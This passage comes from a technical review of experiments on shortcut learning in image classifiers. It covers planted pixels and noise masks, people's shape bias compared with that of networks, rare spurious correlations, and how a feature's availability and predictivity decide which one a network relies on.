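Malhotra and colleagues used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs before being trained on the masked images. They ran an aligned test ("Same"), a swapped test ("Diff") and a removed test ("NoPix"). Both networks were nearly perfect on the aligned test with every mask. The table gives the other results and those of Malhotra and Bowers, who had earlier put the same mask on every image of a class. Chance accuracy is 10%.

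| Planted feature | Swapped test | Removed test |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, identical on every image of a class | 0% | chance |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, varying between images | about chance | near chance |
| Additive noise, varying between images | better than on the removed test | near chance |
| Single pixel, varying between images | at or below chance | near chance, somewhat better for ResNet-101 |

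A network that guessed would sometimes be right, so the zeros show that the networks were following the mask to a wrong class.

The usual precautions against overfitting did not change the pattern. Malhotra and colleagues tried weight decay (penalising large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalisation. They also tried three optimisers and training from scratch. Weight decay and dropout are meant to stop a network from memorising quirks specific to its training sample. But the planted pixel predicts the class equally well in new images from the same source, so there was little reason to expect either method to discourage the network from using it.

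The feature had to be detectable. On the original 32 × 32 images, salt-and-pepper noise at the same rates gave a much weaker signal, and the usual pattern reappeared only when Malhotra and colleagues strengthened the signal. This is because, by a rough count that assumes the ten rates are evenly spaced, neighbouring classes in the small images differ by only 3 or 4 altered pixels, less than the standard deviation of between 6 and 7 from chance variation within a class. In the enlarged images, neighbouring classes differ by about 167 pixels, and the standard deviation is about 46.

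### Earlier training on clean photographs

People bring past experience to a new task, and a network might too if it first learned the objects without a mask. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly 90% of the test images correctly. They then trained it on the same photographs with a class-specific pixel added. Afterwards, its accuracy was 0% on the swapped test and close to chance on the removed test.

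The network had therefore lost an earlier ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The loss function did nothing to prevent this, because the pixel alone was enough to classify every training image. Malhotra and colleagues mention elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects weights important to an earlier task, but leave open whether it would help.

Leaving the pixel out of some training images worked better. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, VGG-16 classified around 70% of pixel-free test images correctly, compared with around 90% after training on unmodified photographs. Accuracy rose as the pixel became rarer, but it was still lower than with unmodified photographs when 70% of the training images had the pixel. Weight decay made the results worse.

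Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm selects features by their predictive power. The results also fit a simpler explanation. Only the images without a pixel, a tenth of the set in the first case, provided a strong training signal for learning the objects, and a network that learns from a tenth of the photographs will usually be less accurate anyway.

### Removing a feature is also a distribution shift

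With the varying additive noise, both networks classified more images correctly on the swapped test, where each image carried another class's noise, than on the removed test, where it carried none. If removing a mask only took information away, the networks should have done at least as well on the removed test, because a swapped mask points to a wrong class.

The networks had apparently learned something about the objects, but could use it only when the image was noisy. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the network relied on the noise to reach any answer. One possible reason is that every training image was grainy, so a clean image produced unfamiliar responses in the early layers. Another is that removing the noise sets the brightness shift to zero in every image. If one class had a shift close to zero in training, the network might assign most clean images to that class, whatever they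 showed, and get about 10% right.

The earlier experiment by Malhotra and Bowers does not distinguish between these explanations. When every image of a class had the same additive noise, with values between −4 and 4, the results followed the expected order, with 0% accuracy on the swapped test and chance accuracy on the removed test. But the varying noise differed from the fixed noise both in its grain, which changed from image to image, and in its average brightness, which indicated the class.

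A network can also fail when a planted feature is removed at test, even if many of its training images were clean. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues planted the pixel in three classes and left the other seven unaltered. VGG-16 correctly classified nearly 90% of images from the seven unaltered classes and nearly 100% of images with the pixel from the other three. Without the pixel, accuracy on those three classes fell below chance. They take this to mean that the network did not apply what it had learned about objects in the seven classes to the other three.

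But in this training set, every image without a planted pixel belonged to one of the seven unaltered classes, so a missing pixel ruled out the other three. Removing the pixel therefore gave the network evidence for a wrong class, just as a swapped test would. Even a network that had learned the shapes of all ten classes could fail this way if it gave more weight to the missing pixel than to the shapes.

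A low score on a test with the planted feature removed therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network never learned the object. When every class had a planted pixel in training, as in the pixel version of shiftMNIST, failure to learn the object is still the most likely cause. But this isn't certain, because training has made the network extremely sensitive to that pixel, and removing it may cause a large change inside the network.

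Including some pixel-free images in training makes the removed test less unfamiliar to the network, but it also makes the network more likely to learn the object, which changes what the experimenter wanted to measure. A swapped test avoids this problem. When accuracy on it is 0%, as it was with the fixed masks, the experimenter can conclude, without knowing how the network handles clean images, that it relied on the mask.

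### Fixed filters in the first layer

The masks in these experiments consist largely of fine detail, which the early stages of human vision partly filter out. Malhotra and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with filters that training could not alter. They used Gabor filters, a standard model of the simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation. A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards its edges. Its real part is

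*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + *γ*²*y*′²) / 2*σ*²) · cos(2π*x*′/*λ* + *φ*),

where *x*′ and *y*′ are the coordinates after rotation to the filter's orientation, *λ* is the width of one full stripe cycle, *φ* shifts the stripes, *γ* sets how elongated the pattern is and *σ* sets its size. Eight orientations, four values of *φ* and two of *γ* gave 64 filters, the same number as in the layer they replaced. Malhotra and colleagues varied *λ* from 3 to 8 pixels and chose sizes to match measurements from macaque monkeys. At *λ* = 5 and the middle setting, *σ* is about 2 pixels, so each output is a weighted sum over a few dozen pixels and one altered pixel has limited influence.

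They trained these networks on greyscale images at the original 32 × 32 size. When *λ* was at least 4 or 5 pixels, accuracy was about the same on the aligned, swapped and removed tests, both for salt-and-pepper noise and for the single pixel. The pixel result is more convincing, because salt-and-pepper noise at the original rates is a weak signal in small images even for an ordinary network.

Additive noise still affected the filtered network, though less than before. The noise encodes the class as a change in overall brightness rather than as fine detail. Gabor filters respond only weakly to uniform brightness, but in some of them the light and dark stripes do not cancel exactly, which may be how the signal passed through the filters.

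Gabor filters reduced accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs from around 95%, for a standard network, to around 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the missing colour and to the use of a single wavelength at a time, so filtering itself accounts for less than the full 25-point drop. They attribute the rest to fine-grained features that help with classification but that people ignore, and regard this part of the loss as evidence that the standard network's accuracy depended on the wrong features.

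That argument is reasonable if the aim is to model human vision, but the 25-point loss would still matter to an engineer. The filters also do not create a shape bias. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a network would still rely on a planted feature instead of the object if the feature were large enough to pass through the filters.

The case for calling such filters innate rests on animal studies. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, an earlier report of the same experiments, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) point out that ordered arrangements of simple cells appear in the visual cortex of animals with no visual experience.

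Researchers have continued to develop fixed early layers. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extend a front end that imitates the primary visual cortex and that earlier work had found to make networks more robust overall. *Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) describes a network with hard-wired first-layer filters. After training on photographs, it performed well on sketches, while conventional networks did not. Sketches keep an object's outline but little of its texture, so this result is more direct evidence about a network's use of shape than resistance to noise is.

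### The same new objects for people and networks

The photograph experiments did not involve people. A person would hardly notice the planted pixel, so failing to use it would be weak evidence about people's preferences. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) designed artificial objects whose features were all large enough to see, and tested people, networks and an ideal statistical learner on them.

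Each image shows 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, arranged in five straight segments. There are five classes, each with its own arrangement of segments, and this arrangement is the shape. The number, size, position and colour of the patches vary from image to image. Each experiment adds one of four non-shape features:

- one patch with a class-specific colour in a class-specific place;
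- one segment with a class-specific colour;
- the average size of the patches;
- the colour of the whole figure.

Malhotra and colleagues checked that people could see even a single patch by asking pilot participants to remember the position of a highlighted patch and click on it in a second image. The median click was off by only a quarter of a patch's width.

Each experiment had 25 participants, recruited online. They saw 300 training images for one second each, chose a class and learned whether they were right. After every 60 images they took a test without feedback, which contained four types of trial:

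| Trial type | Shape | Non-shape feature | Uses only shape | Uses only the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | class A | class A | high | high |
| Conflict | class A | class B | high | low |
| Shape | class A | belongs to no class | high | low |
| Non-shape | segments scattered | class A | low | high |

The last two columns show the expected accuracy of a participant who relies on only one feature. "Both" trials are an aligned test, and "Conflict" trials are a swapped test scored by shape. In "Shape" trials, the second feature usually takes a value that belongs to no class, such as an unused colour, because this changes the image less than deleting the feature would. A participant who uses both features should do well on every type except Conflict, where the features indicate different classes.

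The ideal learner starts without any preference and uses all the evidence. For each class it estimates how often a feature takes each value, using the formula

*P*(value *k* | class) = (*N*ₖ + 1) / (*N* + *K*),

where *N* is the number of training images of that class, *N*ₖ is how many of them had the value *k*, and *K* is the number of possible values. It multiplies these probabilities across features and chooses among the classes by Bayes' rule. Suppose it has seen 60 images of each class, and that shape and colour each take five values. The value that goes with a class has probability 61/65 and any other value 1/65. If the shape indicates class A and the colour class B, the two classes are equally probable, at 61/125 or about 0.49 each. The ideal learner therefore learns both features and is split evenly when they disagree, at least when each counts as a single piece of evidence.

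Unlike the networks, people were about as accurate on Conflict and Shape trials as on Both trials when the planted feature was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size. On Non-shape trials, where chance was 20%, their average accuracy was between 20% and 24%. The exception was the experiment with whole-figure colour, in which 12 people relied on shape, 13 relied on colour and almost nobody used both. Across the four experiments, average accuracy on Both trials ranged from 70% with the patch to 89% with whole-figure colour.

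Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on 2,000 of the new images. Its accuracy was high on Both and Non-shape trials and at or below chance on Conflict trials. It was also above chance on Shape trials in every experiment except the colour one, so it had learned something about shape, but it classified by the other feature when the two conflicted. VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, showed the same pattern.

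### When the other feature is the better one

In a second set of experiments, each with 25 new participants, shape indicated the class in only 80% of the training images. The other 20% had scattered segments, while the non-shape feature was present in every image. The network now relied almost entirely on the non-shape feature, and its accuracy on Shape trials fell close to chance in most experiments. People still relied on shape when the alternative was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size, and answered between 18% and 24% of Non-shape trials correctly. With whole-figure colour, 7 people relied on shape, down from 12, and 18 relied on colour. A drop is expected if people respond to how well a feature predicts the class, but groups of 25 could easily differ that much by chance.

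People had only a modest incentive to look for a better feature, because someone who used shape alone and guessed on the scattered images would get about 84% of the training images right. Across the intermediate tests, no participant switched from one feature to the other. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people kept a feature as long as it brought enough reward.

They then removed the incentive to use shape altogether. In these tests the segments were scattered in every image, and only the non-shape feature indicated the class. Ten people took part for each feature:

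| Non-shape feature | Accuracy with no useful shape | Use of the feature when shape was also useful |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.67% | 13 of 25 people, or 18 of 25 when it was more predictive |
| Average patch size | 52.40% | none detected on average |
| Colour of one segment | 21.47% | none detected on average |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.47% | none detected on average |

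The network learned all four features with high accuracy, but people failed to learn two of them, the patch and the segment colour, even though nothing competed with them. Malhotra and colleagues explained the relevant feature to groups of ten new participants, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and raised the payment. Accuracy for these two features remained at chance, and the overall results did not differ statistically from those without instructions.

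Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limited working memory makes the segment rule hard for people to learn. A person might have to remember five colours from each image and compare them with the colours in earlier images of the same class, and a network has no comparable memory limit.

People who could not learn the patch or the segment colour even on its own were not choosing shape over a usable alternative, so the earlier experiments with those features are weak evidence of a preference for shape. Patch size gives better evidence, because people could partly learn it on its own but ignored it when shape was available. With whole-figure colour, which they learned easily, they split almost evenly between colour and shape. Across the four features, people's use of a feature roughly followed its availability to them, in Hermann and colleagues' sense of the word. Part of the difference between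 people and networks may lie in which features each can extract and remember, rather than in how strongly each favours shape.

Comparisons between people and networks also depend on how long people see the image. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes experiments that showed images for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, to limit the influence of feedback within the brain. Malhotra and colleagues ran controls with 450 training trials, in which images appeared for 100 milliseconds within 10 degrees of the visual field. Accuracy on "Both" trials was lower, at 59.60% in the patch version and 57.20% in the segment version, but people still relied on shape and were at chance on "Non-shape" trials.

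### Can a lifetime of seeing explain the difference?

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that shape bias has a different source in people and in networks. They think networks follow the statistics of the training data, while cognitive constraints restrict what people learn. But the participants had decades of visual experience in a world where shape is a reliable guide to what things are. They may have learned their shape bias long before the experiment, and 300 images of coloured patches would give them little reason to abandon it. Malhotra and colleagues accept that this is possible and cite evidence that intensive teaching of new categories can create a shape bias in very young children.

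To answer the reply, they gave a network comparable experience. They started with a ResNet-50 that had learned a shape bias from ImageNet photographs whose textures an algorithm had replaced, which made shape the more reliable feature. They then trained it on the new objects in two ways, once with all its weights free to change and once with 49 of its 50 layers frozen, so that only the final layer could learn.

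Both versions used shape more than the ordinary network did when the two features were equally predictive, but both preferred the non-shape feature when it was more predictive. Malhotra and colleagues argue that even if networks correctly model how people acquire a shape bias, they do not explain why people keep it when they learn about new objects.

That argument is better evidence that the biases differ in how persistent they are than that they differ in where they come from. People could have learned their bias in childhood and kept it because human learning changes old habits slowly. The frozen network is also a weaker test than it appears. Freezing the layers preserves the features they compute, which can include colour and size as well as shape. But how much each feature counts in the decision depends partly on the final layer, which the experimenters replaced and retrained. The retrained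 network could therefore still detect shape but rely on it less.

The networks also had more training, going through 2,000 images repeatedly until the loss stopped falling, while people saw 300 images once. Malhotra and colleagues reply that the network favoured the non-shape feature from the outset, but they tracked its progress in epochs, and one epoch (a single pass through the training set) contains more than six times as many images as a person saw. They concede that some people might switch features with much more practice, at least for patch size. The best evidence for a cognitive constraint is that people failed on the patch and the segment colour even with instructions and without a competing shape, which no amount of visual experience obviously explains.

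Training on altered textures is also a poor substitute for imitating how human sight develops. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitate human vision from birth to age 25. Early in training the images were blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and they gradually became sharp. They then tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of shape-based answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. For networks trained on a set of 1.5 million photographs, it was 0.34 with ordinary training and 0.90 with the most shape-oriented schedule. Adults score about 0.96.

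They also tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, like the one in the frozen-layer experiment, recognised only 14.32% of the shapes, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary network and 36.21% for the network with the developmental schedule. A high shape-bias score therefore does not guarantee that a network processes shape as people do, and the frozen network's failure is weaker evidence about the effect of experience in general than Malhotra and colleagues suggest.

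In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues found that networks trained to classify large sets of objects lacked people's sensitivity to changes in how an object's parts are related. This counts against the idea that practice at classification is enough to produce that sensitivity, though a different sequence of images might still do so.

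The developmental schedule also makes experience harder to separate from built-in constraints. Lu and colleagues changed only the training images, which favours experience as the explanation. But an infant's view is blurred and faint because the eyes and brain are immature, so biology determines what the experience contains, much as the fixed Gabor filters did for VGG-16. The development of contrast sensitivity mattered most, raising the shape-bias score to 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for the development of visual sharpness alone.

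Lu and colleagues measured the bias in networks immediately after this training. Retraining such a network on the patchwork objects, with the non-shape feature more predictive than shape, would be a closer test of the dispute. If the network still classified by shape, early visual experience could explain why people do too. If it switched to the other feature, as the frozen network did, the case for a separate constraint on human learning would be stronger.

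## Varying how common, how reliable and how easy to detect the planted feature is

In the shiftMNIST experiment and most others like it, every training image carried the planted feature, and the feature always matched the class. Spurious features in ordinary photographs are seldom so regular. A watermark may appear on only a few pictures, and most but not all cows stand on grass. Other experiments therefore vary one property of the planted feature at a time: how many training images carry it, how often it indicates the right class (its predictivity), or how easily a network can extract it (its availability).

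How often a planted feature appears does not determine how well it predicts the label. If ten of the roughly 6,000 zeros in MNIST have a yellow square in the corner and no images of other digits do, the square is very rare but always indicates a zero.

### How few marked images suffice

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to between one and 5,000 training images of a single class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some patterns were small marks, and others brightened every pixel by a random amount, which they drew once and reused for every altered image.

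They measured the effect by running each test image through the network with and without the pattern. Their *spurious score* is the share of test images for which the pattern raises the probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. With the strongest random pattern, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly in all three datasets. Three images are 0.005% of the MNIST training set.

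The network learns the pattern even though the marked images show ordinary zeros, which it could classify by the digit. A training step that raises the score for "0" tends to strengthen the weights from every bright pixel in the image, including the pattern's. Images of other digits would weaken the pattern's weights if they contained it, but none do. In a fully connected network, Yang and colleagues found that the first-layer weights from the marked corner grew as they marked more images.

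The figure of one to three images holds only for a strong pattern. The spurious score correlated closely with how much the pattern changed the pixel values (*r* from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). When fewer than 100 images carried a small mark, only fully connected networks learned the association. A simple convolutional network needed slightly more, and ResNets and VGG-16 did not learn it. With half of a digit's pixels blanked out, fully connected networks still gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9, while the convolutional networks, which were less prone to learn the mark, reacted more. These measurements are evidence against Yang and colleagues' suggestion that networks which react strongly to a few pixels learn small marks more easily.

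Unlike the shiftMNIST networks, which were too insensitive to the object, these networks were too sensitive to the pattern. They had learned the digits, since their accuracy on unmarked MNIST digits stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% however many training images carried the pattern. Exposing their fault requires putting the pattern on images of other classes. On that test, accuracy began to fall further once 10 to 100 training images had carried the pattern. The strongest pattern also lowered accuracy in networks trained without it, so only the additional fall is evidence that a network learned the pattern.

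Rare settings in real photographs can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues tested this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as autumn or dim light. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of it, all from one class. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs made the network significantly more likely to assign that class to other objects in the same setting.

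The association is also hard to remove. Another 70 epochs of training without the marked images left the spurious score roughly unchanged, presumably because none of the remaining images contradicted the pattern. Weight decay and random noise on the inputs lowered the score. Weight decay had not helped in the single-pixel experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, but there the pixel was on most or all of the images, so relying on it greatly reduced the loss. A pattern on ten images reduces the average loss very little, so even a mild penalty on large weights can outweigh that reduction.

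Planting a feature on a few images resembles data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to make the finished model misbehave. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of data poisoning, the model behaves normally unless an image contains a particular mark, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose. The learning process is much the same in both cases. An attacker, however, designs the mark to cause harm unnoticed, while Yang and colleagues want to know when a network begins to learn an accidental regularity. They therefore use simple patterns, vary the number of marked images and record changes in probability too small to alter the answer. They cite a face classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background, which could reveal that such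 a photograph was in the training set.

### When most of a class carries the mark

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a small convolutional network on the dogs, ships and cars of CIFAR-10, with a coloured square in the corner of a share *f* of the dog images. They varied *f* from 0 to 1 in 17 steps and tested the network on dogs without the square (a removed test) and ships with it (a swapped test).

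Accuracy fell on both tests as *f* grew. The network soon classified ships with the square as dogs, but it continued to recognise plain dogs until nearly all the dogs in training had the square. This fits the training set, where every image with a square shows a dog whenever *f* is above zero, but a missing square is only weak evidence against "dog" until *f* is high. With three equally common classes, an image without a square shows a dog with probability (1 − *f*)/(3 − *f*), which is 33% at *f* = 0, 20% at *f* = 0.5 and 2.4% at *f* = 0.95. A test that only removed the square would therefore have missed the network's reliance on it over much of the range.

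In another experiment, Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell sheep from cows, using training images with a red square added to the sheep. The network then often mistook plain sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, highlighted the sheep because the square was missing from the picture. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the error to the training images that had most influenced it and the relevant regions within them.

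### What a network can detect before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked which of several features a network learns to represent. They generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on them. To test what a network represented, they froze it and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict shape, texture or colour from the activations of an upper layer. If the decoder succeeds, the information is accessible in that layer, but the network may not use it.

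Much of the information was accessible before any training. Decoders read colour best from networks with random weights, then shape, then texture, all above chance. A second set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter. Decoders recovered both letters from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, decoders could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but in two of the three layers they read shape less well than before training. When the features were shape and texture, decoders read shape better. In both architectures, the dominant feature was the one that was easier to decode before training. Training could make a perfectly predictive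 feature harder to decode from these ordinary networks, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network could not lose information about the digit.

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network can favor an easy feature over a more predictive one, using strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half contained a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which no linear layer can compute. XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label from 50% to 100%, and tested a five-layer network on strings in which one of the features no longer predicted the label.

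When the easy feature was 80% predictive, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, which was 90% predictive. If the two features err independently, the hard one is right with probability 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69 when they disagree, so the best rule always follows the hard feature. The network had only 256 training examples, but these were enough in principle to find the hard feature, which is the XOR of two of the sixteen inputs. Of the 120 possible pairs, the right one has an XOR that matches about 230 of the 256 labels, while the XOR of a wrong pair matches about 128, with a standard deviation of 8.

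With the easy feature at 65%, the network learned it first but relied on it less as it learned the hard feature.

### Size, variation and overlap

In the string experiment, "easy" means that a simple network can compute the feature. Wolff and Wolff instead looked for visible properties that lead a network to prefer one image feature to another. They used three shapes, three textures and four colours, and gave each class a pair of these features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine training sets of five classes, so that every feature was paired with every other exactly once. After training a ResNet-18 on one set, they showed it all 45 pairs, most of which combined features from two different classes, and counted how often it chose each feature's class.

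The more pixels a feature covered, the more often the network followed it. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed, and they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. The network followed a blue circle less often when its hue varied from image to image, when its colour was closer to that of the green circle, and when it was missing from some images of its class. All three effects were roughly linear.

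Pixel count also affects shape-bias scores on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 0.21 on a set of these pictures in which the texture fills the whole image. When Wolff and Wolff masked the area around the object, the same network scored 0.66.

They propose that preference equals signal minus noise, where signal is the pixel count and noise is the sum of variation, overlap and predictivity. This is more a list of factors than a usable formula, because the terms have no common unit and the formula subtracts predictivity, which should raise preference. Pixel count also doesn't fully explain availability. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, colour and texture cover the same pixels, yet networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture.

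### Changing availability while predictivity stays fixed

A larger or clearer feature may also be a more reliable one, and in an ordinary image it is hard to know the best possible balance between two features. Hermann and colleagues avoided both problems by generating their data from a formula. Each example has a label *y* of −1 or +1 and two hidden values, *z*ₛ for the shortcut feature and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Given the label, the two values follow a normal distribution with means *yμ*ₛ and *yμ*꜀, variances of 1 and a covariance *σ*, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. The best guess from one value alone is its sign, so the predictivity of feature *i* is

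*ρ*ᵢ = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*ᵢ)).

To obtain a predictivity of *ρ*ᵢ, they set the mean to *μ*ᵢ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2*ρ*ᵢ − 1), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28.

The network never receives the hidden values themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *α*ₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + *α*꜀*w*꜀*z*꜀,

where *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions of length 1. Raising *α*ₛ makes the shortcut feature vary over a wider range without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues can also make a feature less available by passing its part of the input through random nonlinear layers, which the network then has to undo.

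For these data, the optimal classifier is a weighted sum of the two hidden values, with weights proportional to *μ*ₛ − *σμ*꜀ for the shortcut and *μ*꜀ − *σμ*ₛ for the core feature. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the core feature should get about 2.5 times as much weight. At a shortcut predictivity of about 0.78, the optimal weight on the shortcut is zero, because it adds no information beyond the core feature. These weights do not depend on *α*, so changing availability does not change the optimal classifier.

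To compare a trained network with this optimum, they test both on a grid of *n* = 900 combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀. With each answer *ŷ* coded as 0 or 1, they calculate

reliance = (2/*n*) · (|Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*꜀)|),

which is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier, so a network that uses the shortcut only as much as it should has a bias of zero.

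When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth in networks trained on data with *ρ*ₛ = 0.85 and *α*ₛ 64 times *α*꜀. On such data, the optimal rule is right about 90.7% of the time and the shortcut alone 85%, so relying entirely on the shortcut would lower accuracy on an ordinary test by less than 6 points. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for simplified two-layer networks.

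They found the same pattern with images of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded *z*ₛ and *z*꜀. When the two shapes were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle the larger the circle was. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square was more predictive.

### When relying on the planted feature is a mistake

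One objection to planted features is that a network's reliance on them is not an error, since the experimenter made the texture predict the class, trained the network to predict the class, and then changed the relation between them. Whether the objection holds depends on how well the planted feature predicted the class in training compared with the core feature.

| Planted feature in training | Best rule on the training distribution | Example |
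|---|---|---|
| As predictive as the core feature (both perfect) | Either feature, or both | shiftMNIST digits on matching textures |
| More predictive | Relies mainly on the planted feature | Patchwork objects whose shape is useful in only 80% of images |
| Less predictive | Relies mainly on the core feature | Easy feature right 80% of the time, XOR right 90% |

When both features predict the label perfectly, as in shiftMNIST, a network can ignore either one without losing training accuracy, so the objection is right. The design is still useful for studying how the network and its training affect which feature it uses. But the objection need not hold when the features are imperfect. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the best combination of two features that are each right 90% of the time is right 92.4% of the time, so a network that ignores one of them makes avoidable errors.

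The objection is strongest when the planted feature is more predictive. In the second set of patchwork experiments, a network that followed the coloured patch instead of the shape did what training rewarded. The ink marks around skin lesions may be a natural example. Making a classifier ignore such a feature requires different data or a different objective, because a better optimiser would only make the classifier use the feature more fully.

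The objection fails if the network favours the planted feature even though it is less predictive than the core feature. The network then does worse than it could even on new images from the training distribution. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments on strings and Hermann and colleagues' on generated data are clear examples. But networks do not always overuse a less predictive feature. Goyal and colleagues' network learned to ignore a colour that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and Adachi and Yamaguchi's learned to use the digits once some of its training images had random backgrounds. In both experiments the core feature, a bar's direction or a digit, was fairly easy to extract.

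### Photographs and pretrained networks

Overuse is harder to establish in photographs because no formula gives the optimal classifier. Hermann and colleagues approximated it for two datasets, Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell far more than the optimal classifier's. Smiling had a similar effect in CelebA when the model had to predict which faces people had labelled attractive.

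This optimal classifier is given the types of bird and background, while the network has to recognise both from about 1,200 photographs. If the network often gets the bird type wrong, its reading of the bird is less reliable than the figure of 0.99 suggests, and some extra reliance on the background is reasonable. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish between failing to extract the core feature and giving it too little weight. The generated data are better evidence of overuse of the spurious feature, because a linear rule can recover both of their features exactly.

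Changes to the images provide more direct evidence that availability matters. Hermann and colleagues kept the background's predictivity fixed while they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, took away the background's colour or fine detail, or added noise to the background. Each change made networks rely more on the bird. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with only its final layer retrained was also sensitive to these changes, although pretraining helped. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) instead measured availability by how closely a feature matches the patterns a network learns fastest. They found that spurious features in real-world image datasets were less predictive but more available than core features.

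Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested a wider range of pretrained networks. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied the probability that the texture matched the photograph's class. In one version, they trained only a simple classifier on top of fixed representations. One was the raw pixels, and the others came from six pretrained networks, including DINOv2, trained without labels, and OpenCLIP, trained on images and text. In the other, they trained all the weights of two convolutional networks. The table gives average results on a swapped test, where chance is 10%.

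| Texture matches class in training | Fixed representation: names object | Fixed representation: follows texture | All weights trained: names object | All weights trained: follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With fixed representations, most of the drop in accuracy came in the last step, when the texture went from usually to always indicating the correct class. The networks gave the classifier on top the same information about the objects in every row, so only that classifier could have caused the change. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, accuracy was 35.6% for classifiers trained with a perfectly predictive texture and 65.9% for those trained with an uninformative one. Good pretrained features did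 not prevent reliance on the texture. The order of these results stayed the same when the researchers made the texture fainter or stronger.

The networks with all weights trained mostly followed a texture that was wrong in a quarter of the training images, but this does not clearly show that they overused it. They had learned little about objects, since they named the object in only 30.5% of conflicting images even when the texture had been useless in training. A texture with a match probability of 75% is also strong evidence, because with ten classes it favours its own class over any other by 0.75 to 0.25/9, or 27 to 1. An optimal classifier should go against the texture only when the evidence from the object is stronger than that, and these networks often did not get such strong evidence from the object.

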